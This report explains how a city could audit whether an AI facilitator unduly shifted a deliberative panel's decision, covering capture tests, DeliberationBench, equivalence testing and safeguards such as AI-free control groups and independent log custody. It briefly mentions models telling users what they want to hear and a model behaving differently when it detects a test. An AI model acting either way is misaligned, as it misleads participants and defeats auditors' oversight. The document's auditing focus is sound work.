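*The decision changes.* Under this test, an AI has captured a panel if the panel would have decided differently without it. The running example counts as capture because the AI raised support from 57% to 62%, past the 60% needed. The test fits what the losing side cares about, but the result depends as much on how close the vote is as on what the AI does. A one-point push is enough to change the decision of a panel that would otherwise have ended at 59%, and a minor accident such as a broken microphone could do the same. Yet an AI could lower support from 80% to 61% without it counting as capture.

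*The AI moves opinion more than an equal member would.* In a group of five humans and one AI, an equal member would account for one sixth of the movement, or about 17%. In the running example, support rose by 12 points and the AI accounted for 5 of them, or 42%. An equal member would have accounted for 2. This test suits an AI participant best, because a facilitator has no vote and many people would say its fair share of the movement is zero.

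*The AI moves opinion more than a human moderator would.* A human facilitator would have brought support to 61%, a 4-point effect compared with having no facilitator. The AI's 5-point effect is larger, but no realistic experiment could detect the 1-point difference. The result also depends on which human moderator the city compares the AI with. Five points is small compared with the 14- and 20.5-point differences in votes under Spada and Vreeland's slanted moderators, or with the third of the variation that leaders accounted for on many questions in São Tomé and Príncipe. Those results show how much influence a human can have, but not how much is acceptable.

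One test for capture is whether the AI moves opinion the same way in many groups or on many topics. The five-point average is not enough to apply this test, because the AI may have added about 5 points in every group, or 25 points in one group out of five and nothing in the others. The city would need each group's results, and preferably those of other panels that used the same AI.

The table takes four panels and applies the tests that need only averages. In each panel, 60% support is enough to pass, and a human moderator would have an effect of 4 points.

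| Panel | Before | Without the AI | With the AI | AI's effect | Decision changes? | AI's share of the movement | More than a human moderator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% | 57% | 62% | +5 | yes | 42% | yes |
| Close vote | 50% | 59% | 60% | +1 | yes | 10% | no |
| Safe majority | 50% | 70% | 80% | +10 | no | 33% | yes |
| Large swing | 20% | 57% | 62% | +5 | yes | 12% | yes |

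The running example is the only case in which all three tests indicate capture. In the close vote, a one-point effect counts as capture because it happened to change the decision. In the safe majority, a ten-point effect doesn't change the decision. The large swing has the same final results as the running example, both with and without the AI, but the AI's share falls below one sixth because the residents changed their minds so much for other reasons.

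### Why shares of influence are contestable

The AI's share of the shift depends on which total is used, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Support rose 7 points without the AI, but not all of that rise came from the residents' arguments. If briefing papers and news coverage account for 3 of those points, discussion accounts for 9 of the 12 points gained with the AI present, and the AI's 5 points are 56% of those 9.

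The share also stops making sense when the AI and other influences push in opposite directions. Suppose support starts at 50% and would have fallen to 47% without the AI, but rises to 52% with it. The AI's effect is 5 points and the total movement is 2 points, so its share is 250%.

Overlapping influences are harder to divide. Suppose that residents who read the AI's messages alone at home would move by 9 points, residents who meet without the AI would move by 7, and residents who do both would move by 12. Removing the AI then reduces the shift by 5 points, and removing the human discussion reduces it by 3. Either one alone would have produced the remaining 4 points, for example because the AI and the residents make many of the same arguments. The AI's share is therefore 5/12 if the auditor counts the humans first and 9/12 if she counts the AI first. The Shapley value, a method from game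 theory for dividing a joint result, averages over the possible orders. It gives the AI (5 + 9)/2 = 7 points, or 58%, which is a fair compromise but still a convention.

An experiment with AI participants shows how much the choice of measure matters. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* reports on a game in which 24 players, some human and some AI, described the same abstract shape for 40 rounds. Each round paired players at random, and the humans earned more when their description was similar to their partner's. In one session, AI agents made up a third of the players and contributed 60.7% of the final vocabulary, which looks like nearly twice their fair share.

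However, the researchers had already divided each side's use of a word by its share of the players, so agents who contributed in proportion to their numbers would score 50% rather than 33%. Undoing that step suggests that the agents made roughly 44% of the early uses of the words that lasted, which is more than their 33% share of the players but well below twice that share.

The researchers also grouped the descriptions by meaning and calculated who had introduced each idea. Their published ratio implies that the agents scored about 36% on this measure, where an equal contribution would again be 50%. The agents therefore supplied more than their share of the words but less than their share of the ideas, so an auditor who applied the equal-member test to this session could report either result. The participant numbers imply only one session for each mix of humans and agents, so chance may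 account for some of these figures. Describing a shape is also very different from debating a policy.

One sixth is only an average, since human members also differ in influence. If a well-informed resident often moves her group by 5 points, an AI that does the same is unusual only in being present in every group. It would be fairer to compare the AI with the range of influence among human members, but measuring that range would require many groups with and without particular people. Until somebody does this, an effect in points relative to a stated alternative is easier to defend than a share.

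### The same direction in many groups

Political scientists already have a way to test whether some members regularly pull a group towards their own views. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined whether groups move towards the opinions of their more advantaged members, meaning men and people with more education or income. They call this "domination" and measure it as

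D = (A₂ − A₁) × R,

where A₁ and A₂ are the group's average opinion before and after the discussion, on a scale from 0 to 1. R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. D is positive when the group moves towards the advantaged members' starting position, whether that position was for or against the proposal.

A single group's shift proves little, because a group may move either way even after a good discussion. One study therefore combined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls. It found no routine or strong domination by advantaged members, and if anything the groups moved slightly away from those members' views. Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, is one of the researchers, and they note that the results depend on how organisers design the discussion.

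An auditor can adapt the formula by setting R according to the AI's position instead. To find that position, readers who don't know how the group voted could judge which way the AI's messages leaned. Suppose a panel discusses two proposals:

| Proposal | Before | After | Lean of the AI's messages | Movement | Movement towards the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street | 0.50 | 0.58 | in favour | +0.08 | +0.08 |
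| Raise parking charges | 0.50 | 0.44 | against | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The average movement is only 0.01, but the average movement towards the AI is 0.07. Shifts towards the AI that go in opposite directions on different topics cancel out in the first average but add up in the second.

The test still needs AI-free groups, because support for the closure also tends to rise without the AI. Suppose support rises in 16 of 20 groups that have the AI. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 16 rises would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. But if support also rises in 14 of 20 AI-free groups, the difference is two groups, which chance could easily explain.

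A more fundamental difficulty is that a shift shared across groups may come from good arguments, as it may have in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly. An AI that corrects the same false rumour about the cost in every group will raise support in most of them. Luskin and colleagues describe a "full-consideration" attitude, the view a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Correcting the rumour moves people towards that attitude, so the consistent shift improves the outcome.

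Results on several topics can help to separate the two explanations. If an AI moves panels towards the same party's position on parking, schools and taxes, error correction is a less likely explanation, although people's errors could also lean one way. To settle the matter, an auditor would need to know which way opinions ought to move, but nobody can directly observe the attitudes people would hold after full consideration.

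### Deliberative polls as a standard

*DeliberationBench*, by Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx, instead compares an AI's influence with the opinion changes in past deliberative polls, which it treats as an example of legitimate influence. This standard does not require anyone to decide which policy is right, because people who disagree about tax can still agree that balanced briefings, experts and discussion are a fair way to change someone's mind.

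The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. These are all 2025 models, and developers have since released more capable ones.

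Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with the model. The rest, the control group, talked to it about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. They instructed the models discussing policy only to hide their name and maker. They encouraged participants to treat the model as a discussion partner. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Everyone rated the proposals on a 0–10 scale before and after.

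About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots, counting movement in either direction. Both averages include the ordinary variation between two answers from the same person.

The main finding is that support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction in the chats as in the deliberative polls. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), but not in the control group (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26). The researchers conclude from this that discussing the topic caused the similarity. That is plausible, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the groups differ, especially when the control group is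 only a third as large.

The spread of people's answers, measured by standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose by 0.11 in the chats on political questions and by 0.10 in those on chatbots. The rise from before to after the chats was significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed in the chats (+0.03). The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, whereas a human opponent would have disagreed with them.

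In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt found no significant differences in influence between the six models, which they call encouraging. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. With samples that small, the experiment would miss a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two models on a proposal one time in five.

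#### The researchers' caveats

Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation of zero, and especially a negative one, as a warning, but they do not regard a perfect correlation as ideal or want developers to train models to match the polls. A model could move people in the expected direction by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. It could also influence people better than a poll would, in which case it would be a mistake to penalise it for the difference. They would investigate large differences one by one and worry most about those that benefit the company behind the model.

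The polls are an imperfect standard too. Experts choose what goes into the briefing papers, and no choice is completely neutral. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their opinions differently. The results become outdated, which is why the researchers left out questions on immigration. All the participants were American. The idea that deliberation makes influence legitimate comes from Western liberal democracy, so people in other traditions may not accept it.

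#### What the benchmark would miss

The experiment involved one person and one chatbot at a time. In a group, a message from the AI reaches everyone at once, and a resident who knows the street can contradict it. An AI can also agree with one user far more easily than with five people who disagree with each other. The rise in the spread of opinion may therefore not occur in groups, and the reassuring association may not either.

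A shift in a similar direction also does not show that people reached it by a similar process, as the researchers acknowledge. Models and briefing papers may draw on the same expert opinion, so people could shift the same way because the model stated a conclusion confidently, without having weighed any reasons. The original poll participants had heard opponents and questioned experts before they changed their views.

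Correlation also ignores any shift common to all proposals. Suppose deliberation changes support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, while an AI changes it by +2, +1 and 0. The correlation is 1, even though the AI pushed every proposal one point further towards support than deliberation did. Such a shift is realistic, since the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested moved posts towards "in favour" on nearly every topic. Tripling every one of the AI's effects would not change the correlation either. An auditor should therefore report the difference between the AI's effect and the poll's on each proposal as well as the correlation.

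The standard also seems to include changes that deliberation didn't cause, because it appears to use participants' before-and-after changes without subtracting those of a control group. In other countries' parts of the Meta forum, which supplied 36 of the 65 proposals, people who only answered the surveys sometimes changed their views as much as those who deliberated.

The positive association is thus some evidence against the worst case, in which models push people the opposite way from deliberation, but it is too weak to support the suggestion in *DeliberationBench* that the models' effects are "broadly epistemically desirable".

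### Direction and process before size

Many of these researchers think that how an AI influences people, and in which direction, matters more than how much. People deliberate partly to change their minds, so an AI with no effect is not the ideal. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that rewarding models for leaving opinions unchanged could lead them to prevent changes that users themselves want. Even a small effect can involve all the concerns listed in *DeliberationBench*: political bias, influence unconnected to the truth, and influence that bypasses people's reasoning.

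The charity experiment supports this view. A 5.5-point shift away from one charity would be unremarkable if a member had argued for it openly, but it came from a facilitator that was supposed to be neutral. Parisi and colleagues consider this an accountability problem because the usual consensus measures showed nothing wrong. They recommend separately reporting the effect on agreement, the shifts on each topic and the conduct of the discussion.

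Practitioners Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) go further in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, judging a tool by whether it leaves participants more capable of deliberating than they were at the start. They object to giving a language model the transcripts and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". One facilitator told them that sorting ideas into themes is the heart of the process, and others have noticed groups lose energy when an AI takes over that work. By this standard, an AI could do serious damage without shifting the outcome, because even if it wrote exactly the conclusions the residents would have reached, they would not have worked them out themselves.

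Chwalisz and colleagues do not reject all AI summaries. They describe a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, which deliberated in seven languages and used AI to write a summary for each participant in their own language. Facilitators checked the summaries before participants received them. One of the researchers co-founded Dembrane, the company that makes the tool, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing. The researchers propose measuring participants' abilities over time with interviews, surveys and observation, but they have not yet developed the metrics, so an auditor can't yet use their standard as a pass-or-fail test.

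Participants' own judgement is easier to collect. In the shape-describing game, people in a session with 75% AI agents agreed with the final description less than people in a session with 12.5%, although both groups had converged strongly. The session with 75% AI agents had only six humans, so the result is tentative. Still, an auditor should take it seriously if members settle on something they don't endorse. Members' approval of an outcome is less informative than their disapproval, as the charity experiment showed.

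The size of the shift still matters, because a chair can behave badly without capturing the result. An AI chair might interrupt one side twice as often, for example, and the panel might still reach the decision it would have reached anyway. Judgements about process are also harder to check than a difference in votes. A reasonable approach is to use size to decide how urgently to investigate, and direction and process to decide whether the AI has captured the outcome. The city would then need to specify in advance which effects are too small to investigate.

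### Showing that an effect is small enough to ignore

A non-significant result from an ordinary significance test is not evidence that an AI's effect was negligible, though Lakens (2017) notes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often treat it as such. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that no study, however large, can show that an effect is exactly zero, because results always vary randomly around the true value. In 1954, the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann suggested testing instead whether a difference is smaller than the smallest one of practical interest.

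This is called *equivalence testing*. The auditor first sets a tolerance, the largest effect that the city is willing to ignore. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For large samples, the calculations are

z₁ = (estimate + tolerance) / standard error,

z₂ = (estimate − tolerance) / standard error.

The auditor can call the effect small enough to ignore only if z₁ is above 1.645, which rules out an effect below the negative tolerance, and z₂ is below −1.645, which rules out an effect above the positive one.

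Suppose the city sets a tolerance of 3 points, and a trial estimates the AI's effect at 5 points with a 95% interval from −1 to 11. The standard error is about 3.1, so z₁ is 2.6 and z₂ is 0.65. The trial rules out a push of more than 3 points against the closure but not one in favour, so the auditor can't clear the AI. But the interval also includes effects within the tolerance, including zero, so she can't conclude that the AI's effect amounted to capture either.

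Other results would allow a conclusion:

| Estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion with a tolerance of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 to 11 | undecided |
| 5 | 3.5 to 6.5 | larger than the tolerance |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | small enough to ignore |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | real, but small enough to ignore |

The last row shows why statistical significance is a poor test for capture. The interval excludes zero, so the AI almost certainly had an effect, but the city had decided beforehand that an effect of this size was acceptable. An effect above the tolerance isn't automatically capture either, but somebody should examine its direction and the process.

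Clearing an AI takes a lot of data. With groups of five and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, getting an interval from −1 to 11 requires about 185 groups with the AI and 185 without. The city would need about 1,650 groups of each kind to have an 80% chance of clearing an AI that has no effect, with a tolerance of 3 points. Adjusting for opening opinions would reduce that number, but a single panel would still have far too few groups. A developer, or several cities using the same model, could pool their trials.

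### Choosing the tolerance

*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to choose the smallest effect of interest. For a panel, the tests for capture provide starting points, such as an equal member's share of the movement (2 points in the running example) or the human facilitator's effect (4 points). A tolerance based on the margin of the vote would be more relevant to the decision, but nobody knows the margin before the vote.

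The variation that comes from selecting participants at random is another possible guide. Suppose the city selects 500 residents at random and they meet in groups of five, again with an intraclass correlation of 0.2. Even without an AI, the final support would vary from panel to panel with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the city accepts that much random variation, it could argue that an AI effect of 2 points is no worse.

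The argument works for one panel, but not for an AI that many panels use. Over 25 panels, chance differences between panels largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.6 points, but an AI that adds 2 points every time still adds 2 points to the average. The tolerance for a consistent shift should therefore be lower than for a random shift of the same size, and it should fall as more panels use the same model.

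The city should publish its tolerance before the panel meets, ideally after asking the residents how large a shift they would accept. Somebody who sets the tolerance after seeing an estimate of 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11, can clear the AI by choosing 12.

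## What an audit begun after the event cannot establish

Suppose the city planned no audit. Every group met with the AI, support for closing the street to cars rose from 50% to 62%, and the city closed it. A month later, shopkeepers complain that the AI talked the residents into it, and the city hires an auditor. She receives a complete log of the meetings and the results of both polls.

She can learn a lot about the AI's conduct from these records. She can check whether its claims about costs were true, whether it called on one side more often, and whether a reservation disappeared between two drafts. But the city wants to know how many of the 12 points came from the AI. It may argue that the records are enough, on three premises:

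- The auditor can infer how the panel would have ended without the AI.
- Everything the AI influenced is in the log.
- Residents can report what changed their minds.

If all three were true, a subtraction would give the AI's effect. Each of them fails in quite ordinary cases.

### Inferring the missing outcome

Two cities can have identical records, with support for the closure ending at 62% in both, even though the AI had very different effects. In one city, undecided residents would have come round to the closure anyway, and support would have reached 61% without the AI. In the other, it would have stayed at 50%. The AI's effect is 1 point in the first city and 12 in the second. The auditor can't tell the two apart, because both sets of records cover only meetings that had the AI. A more detailed log wouldn't solve this, because it still wouldn't show what would have happened without the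 AI.

The auditor can still calculate *bounds*, the smallest and largest effects that fit the records. The AI's effect is the 62% support in the vote minus the support there would have been without the AI. That support could have been anything from 0% to 100%, so without further assumptions the effect lies between −38 and +62 points. Whatever the vote, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero, and polling more residents does not narrow it.

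Only an assumption about the missing outcome can narrow it. Suppose that groups without the AI would have moved by at most m points from the opening 50%. Then

12 − m ≤ AI's effect ≤ 12 + m.

| Largest movement without the AI (m) | Support without the AI | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 45% to 55% | +7 to +17 |
| 10 points | 40% to 60% | +2 to +22 |
| 15 points | 35% to 65% | −3 to +27 |
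| 50 points (no assumption) | 0% to 100% | −38 to +62 |

With m at 10, the auditor can conclude that the AI raised support by at least 2 points. She can't quite conclude that it changed the decision, because if the increase was only 2 points, support would have been 60% without the AI, which is enough to pass.

A stronger assumption gives a more precise answer but is more likely to be wrong. In the original version of the example, the AI-free groups moved by 7 points and the AI's effect was 5. An auditor who assumed a movement of at most 5 points without the AI would report an effect between +7 and +17, which excludes the true value.

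The best justification for a limit of 10 points is a record of similar panels that met without an AI. If this panel was no more likely to move far than any of n earlier ones, the chance that it would have moved further than all of them is 1/(n + 1). If all the earlier panels stayed within 10 points, the chance of this one breaking the limit is therefore at most about 5% with 20 earlier panels, and at most 20% with four. The earlier panels must resemble this one in their question, briefing, group size and length, and there is no formula for deciding whether they do. Large movements do happen, as in the South Korean poll where support for aid rose by 35 points.

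Other grounds for judging how residents would have voted are weaker. People who only answered the surveys may have changed their views very little, but they had no briefing or discussion. A simulated panel adds the simulator's own error. The auditor's impression that residents have firm views about parking is not evidence of how they would have voted.

As with the tolerance, an auditor who chooses the limit after seeing the result can also choose the conclusion. She should publish the results for a range of limits and state that any limit below 12 implies that the AI raised support, while a limit of 12 or more does not. Readers can then decide whether the residents might have moved that far on their own.

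### Influence that leaves no trace in the log

An AI can influence a deliberation before the log begins. Suppose the city used the AI to draft the agenda in the spring, and the AI proposed a choice between closing the street all day and closing it from ten until six. Nobody at the June meetings considers widening the pavements and leaving the traffic in place, because that option was never on the list, and the log shows a fair discussion of the two options that were.

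Briefing material can have the same effect. If an AI condensed the public's submissions into two pages and residents read them before the opening poll, any influence is already part of the 50%. An auditor could not detect it from the log or the change between the polls. Such an influence is plausible. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw AI summaries of four publicly debated issues with people who saw none, and found that attitudes and support for policies moved towards the summaries' stance. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but support for policies did not.

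Reading a summary first also matters in shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to rate four Amazon products for a friend after reading the product description, and again after reading each of an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves. In their statistical model, the summary moved attitudes 0.89 points in its own direction on a five-point scale when people read it before the reviews, but only 0.39 points when they read it afterwards. The summaries were entirely positive or entirely negative, so a real briefing would probably move people less. Still, an AI summary is likely to have the most influence if a city sends it out before everything else.

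The log records the *order of speakers*, but the AI's influence on it is easy to miss because residents speak every word. An AI that manages the queue could let shopkeepers open the discussion in most groups. It is uncertain whether this would change votes. In the shopping experiment, people's own reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, but Spada and Vreeland's rule about taking turns seemed to affect one of their two votes. The auditor can't observe what another order would have done, because the log contains only the order the AI chose.

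Omissions from a summary are hard to detect afterwards. If residents read only a summary of 300 comments, they cannot react to an objection it omits, so the log shows no reaction. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that AI summaries depend on the order in which the model receives people's opinions. The same 300 comments in a different order might therefore have given residents a different picture of what their neighbours thought.

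An auditor who has the original comments can look for omissions, but even with thousands of comments to check, she can't replace human readers with a language model to settle a dispute over whether the summary was fair. The same study asked models to repeat 900 assessments that people had made of AI summaries. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ones never exceeded 0.4 on any measure. A smaller model that the researchers trained for the task averaged about 0.48. Only one person rated each item, so some of the mismatch reflects differences between individual raters.

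Residents are unlikely to report the gap themselves. Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they had all the information they needed. When the summary flatly contradicted the reviews, they still said yes in about 81% of cases. Someone who sees only the summary has even less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### What participants say moved them

The auditor could interview the residents, but a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), shows how badly such interviews can mislead. The researchers asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued persistently against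 the group's view.

The persuader made opponents of busing much more favourable to it and turned most supporters against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that the answers would be checked against the first survey. Students in a control group remembered accurately, but those who had met the persuader recalled opinions close to their new ones. The former supporters remembered having been against busing. None of the students who had met the persuader said that the discussion had changed their mind.

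The opening survey revealed a shift that the students did not notice. So if a city has no opening poll, an auditor can't reconstruct one by asking residents afterwards what they used to think. Even with an opening poll, residents who believe they never changed their minds can't tell the auditor what changed their minds.

People also credit the wrong cause. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, the psychologist Norman Maier casually set one cord swinging, and people typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by turning a cord into a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some participants had earlier seen a useless hint, and all of them said it had helped.

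Nisbett and Wilson argue that people infer the causes of their judgements from what seems plausible, rather than observing them. They expect people to report an influence accurately when it is both noticeable and a believable cause. If they are right, a resident might correctly credit an argument that the AI made openly, but overlook the effect of the order of speakers or the choice of options. Critics have since disputed that people have so little access to their own reasoning, and argue that researchers should study when such reports are accurate.

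Experiments with AI suggest that people's reports of what influenced them are somewhat informative. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people moved further towards the AI's position on claims they could check than on matters of opinion, and they also reported more influence on the checkable claims (an average rating of 66.6 against 54.5). In the shopping experiment, people were asked to rank the summary and the reviews by helpfulness, and in about two thirds of cases they ranked higher the one that had moved them more.

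The errors in that experiment tended to understate the AI summary's influence. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had the larger influence in about 27–28%. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and a person may be moved by something without finding it helpful. If the pattern holds in deliberations, interviews would tend to understate the AI's influence there too.

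People can notice an influence and still be swayed by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) studied AI advice that used personal details about its recipients. The recipients often recognised this and acknowledged that it had affected them, but their rankings still moved. A resident who tells the auditor "I knew it was only the AI talking" may have changed her vote anyway.

Satisfaction surveys are even less useful, since participants in the charity experiment preferred the facilitators that shifted their donations. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends evaluating the quality of deliberation instead of users' satisfaction. Interviews can't give the city a figure for how much the AI shifted the outcome, but they are still worth doing because a resident may mention a private message or a missing option that the auditor can then investigate.

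### A panel that meets only once

Holding the panel again without the AI would not reliably show what the residents would have decided without it the first time, because they would remember the first discussion and would have lived with the closed street. A new panel of other residents would show how the AI affects panels of that kind, but not how it affected this one.

Suppose trials in other cities find that the AI raises support by 5 points on average, and that its true effect varies between panels with a standard deviation of 4 points. This panel ended at 62%, 2 points above the 60% needed, so the AI changed the decision only if it raised support here by more than 2 points. If the effects follow a bell curve and nothing distinguishes this panel from the others, there is about a 77% chance that it did. The city could reasonably act on that figure, for example by holding a new vote, but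 it still could not tell the shopkeepers that their street was closed because of the AI.

### Searching through many outcomes

An auditor who starts with a full log can measure many outcomes, such as support for each option, the tone of each summary, shifts among older residents, or speaking time after each of the AI's questions. If she tests 20 independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the AI had no effect.

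Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many tests the auditor ran. In the charity experiment, readers can allow for eighteen comparisons because Parisi and colleagues published the results for all nine charities. If an auditor reports one striking finding without disclosing her other tests, readers cannot tell whether to multiply its p-value by five or by fifty. She may not know either, because she would have abandoned some ideas after glancing at the data.

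The AI's supplier can also benefit from choosing the outcome measure after the deliberation, because it can report that the AI had no significant effect on consensus and leave out the shifts on particular options.

An auditor who starts after the event can still avoid testing an idea on the same discussions that suggested it. She can randomly set aside half of the groups before reading anything, search freely in the other half, and then test her best one or two findings on the groups she set aside. This halves the data for the final test, and it can't make up for a lack of AI-free groups.

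### When the operator holds the records

The company that runs the AI usually holds the log, the instructions and the model. An auditor who depends on the company for these can examine only what it provides. Deleting entries from a log does not always leave a gap, and a log that nobody has altered may still be incomplete. The system might save messages to the whole group but not private prompts to individual residents, or keep the latest instructions but not the version used at the first meeting.

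The auditor can compare the log with residents' screenshots or a recording of the room. This might reveal a missing message, but it can't reveal drafts that the system discarded or an instruction that no resident saw.

A finding can be right even if the auditor depends on the operator. Parisi and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and the facilitators that shifted donations away from the Global Fund for Women ran on Google's own model, so researchers can publish results that are awkward for their employer. The designers of the Habermas Machine also tested it for bias themselves, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable bias. Outsiders can't know, however, which other tests a company has run and not published. The same problem arises, in a milder form, when an auditor needs the company's permission to publish or its goodwill to get the next contract.

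### What to arrange beforehand

Five arrangements would have given the city's auditor much of what she lacks:

| Arrangement | Gap it closes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved AI-free groups | The missing outcome: the auditor can estimate it instead of assuming it | The effect on any one group |
| Registered analysis plan | The search through many outcomes | Effects that nobody thought of in advance |
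| Saved model versions and prompts | What the AI would have written if the comments or instructions had been different | How residents would have responded |
| Polls at fixed points | Unreliable memories, and influence from the briefing | What caused the changes between polls |
| Independent custody of logs | Reliance on the operator's copy | Influence outside the log |

*Reserved AI-free groups* are the most valuable of the five. Suppose the panel has 100 groups of five, with the intraclass correlation of 0.2 used earlier, and the city randomly reserves 20 groups. If the estimated effect is 5 points, its 95% interval runs from about −9 to +19. That interval is about 28 points wide, compared with 100 points using only the log and polls without assumptions. It is wider than the range from +2 to +22, but it depends on a random draw rather than someone's judgement of how far residents would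 have moved.

The reserved groups must have no exposure to the AI from the first stage where it is used. Suppose an AI-written briefing goes to every group and raises support by 4 points in all of them. Support is then 62% in the groups with the AI facilitator and 57% in the reserved groups, and the 5-point difference measures only the facilitator's effect. Without the AI, support would have been 53%, so the AI's full effect is 9 points. To measure it, the city would have to give the reserved groups a briefing and a list of options that people prepared without the AI.

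A *registered analysis plan* is a dated public document that names the outcomes, the comparison, the tolerance and the rules for excluding groups. Wang and colleagues registered theirs, including a prediction that shoppers would side with the AI summary when it conflicted with the reviews. The opposite happened, and because the plan was public, they could not hide the failed prediction. Readers can also see from the plan that the comparison between rankings and influence came later. The auditor can still explore other outcomes if she labels them exploratory.

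*Saved model versions and prompts* let the auditor give the AI the same comments in a different order, or remove a single instruction. If a company hosts the model, the city needs a contract that keeps the exact version available, because the company may otherwise replace it under the same name. The city should also archive the settings and discarded drafts. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, so the auditor should also check that the saved version reproduces the style and content of its messages from the real meetings.

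The organiser should poll residents before they receive the briefing, after they have read it, and again after the discussion, much as in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Fixing these times in advance stops the organiser from polling just after a persuasive message.

For *independent custody*, the platform can send a copy of every message and every change of instructions to a third party as soon as it occurs. A cheaper method is for the operator to publish a cryptographic hash of the log after each session. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A matching hash shows that nobody has edited the log since the hash was published, but not that the log was complete at that point, so a direct copy is safer. The custodian should answer to neither the supplier nor the officials who chose the AI, since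 both have an interest in the result.
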